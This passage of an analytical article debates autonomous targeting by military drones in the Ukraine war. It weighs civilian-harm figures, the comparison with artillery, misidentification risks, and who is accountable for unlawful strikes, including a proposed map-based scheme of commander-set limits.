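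These objections show that human approval can be weak, but they don't show that attacks would be safer without it. Crews can also get round jamming without autonomous target selection. Carey acknowledged that fibre-optic drones keep their link, and target lock leaves the choice of target to the pilot. Autonomous target selection mainly makes it possible to attack when the link fails before the pilot has seen a target to mark, or when there are more drones than the available pilots can supervise.

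Supporters also argue that precise guidance can reduce civilian deaths, and that releasing an autonomous drone against soldiers miles away is no different from firing artillery at them. Russia has made a similar argument about precision in UN talks. Mako answered in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up 120 percent from the year before. Many short-range drones have pilots who watch live video, and Mako described Russian operators deliberately hunting civilians. His figures show that precision does not protect people from an army that means to hit them, and they are equally strong evidence against treating the human operator as a sufficient safeguard.

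The comparison with artillery also has a weakness. A gun crew chooses a place, and the shell lands there or nearby within a minute or two. A drone flying 25 kilometres at 60 miles per hour takes more than 15 minutes to arrive, and if it then searches for a target, it may attack something that nobody knew was there when it was launched.

### The case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross opposes automated targeting without human oversight. One fear is that software will mistake civilians or civilian objects for targets. Nick Turse raised this fear in his introduction to Gordon (2026), *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, when he discussed a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with about 1,000 autonomous drones a night. Each drone would use terrain matching and dive when it detected something that resembled its target. Turse also warned of danger to passengers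 and airport staff even if the software worked perfectly. Ukraine had not carried out the plan when he wrote in August 2026.

Fedorov answered critics of AI weapons in an interview for Kramer's *Enter the killer robots*, saying that "the risks are not as high as you think". His aides said the technology mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers. This is more reassuring for tanks than for trucks, because civilians also drive trucks and recognising one does not establish whose it is. Volkov's crews had also already seen software mistake the glint of puddles for vehicles. The focus on equipment may not last either. The ministry has given companies access to a library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos for training AI, including footage of people running and hiding from drones.

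The other main objection concerns responsibility. Mako asked in Small Wars Journal who would answer for an unlawful attack: the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. He also pointed out that a drone with no link may leave no operator log or video for investigators. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had more evidence than he feared, because some drones failed to explode and they could read the computer. Even so, none of the published findings identified the person who had programmed the route, and an army could encrypt the computers in future drones.

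Carey argues that commanders remain responsible, and that the law should focus on decisions they can make carefully before launch. A commander would divide the map into cells, rate the risk in each, and set how much autonomy a drone may use there and when that permission expires. The commander might permit attacks on a defined class of vehicle in an empty stretch of enemy territory, but allow only direct human control or systems with a higher safety rating in a cell with a hospital. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so the limits would hold even under jamming. If its position became too uncertain or the permission expired, it would have to switch to a more restrictive mode. After a bad strike, investigators could ask who had classified the cell and whether that person had done it properly. Carey concedes that the hard part would be keeping the map accurate as the battle moved.

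Russia's official position is partly similar. According to Mako's Lieber Institute article, Russia accepts that the commander who assigns a mission is accountable, and it lists limits on target types, area and time among the suitable controls. But it holds that each state should decide how to exercise control, and it opposes new binding rules. By that standard, at least the commander who ordered the attack in Zaporizhzhia is accountable for it. Outsiders would still depend on Russia to identify that commander and to disclose what limits, if any, were set on the drone.
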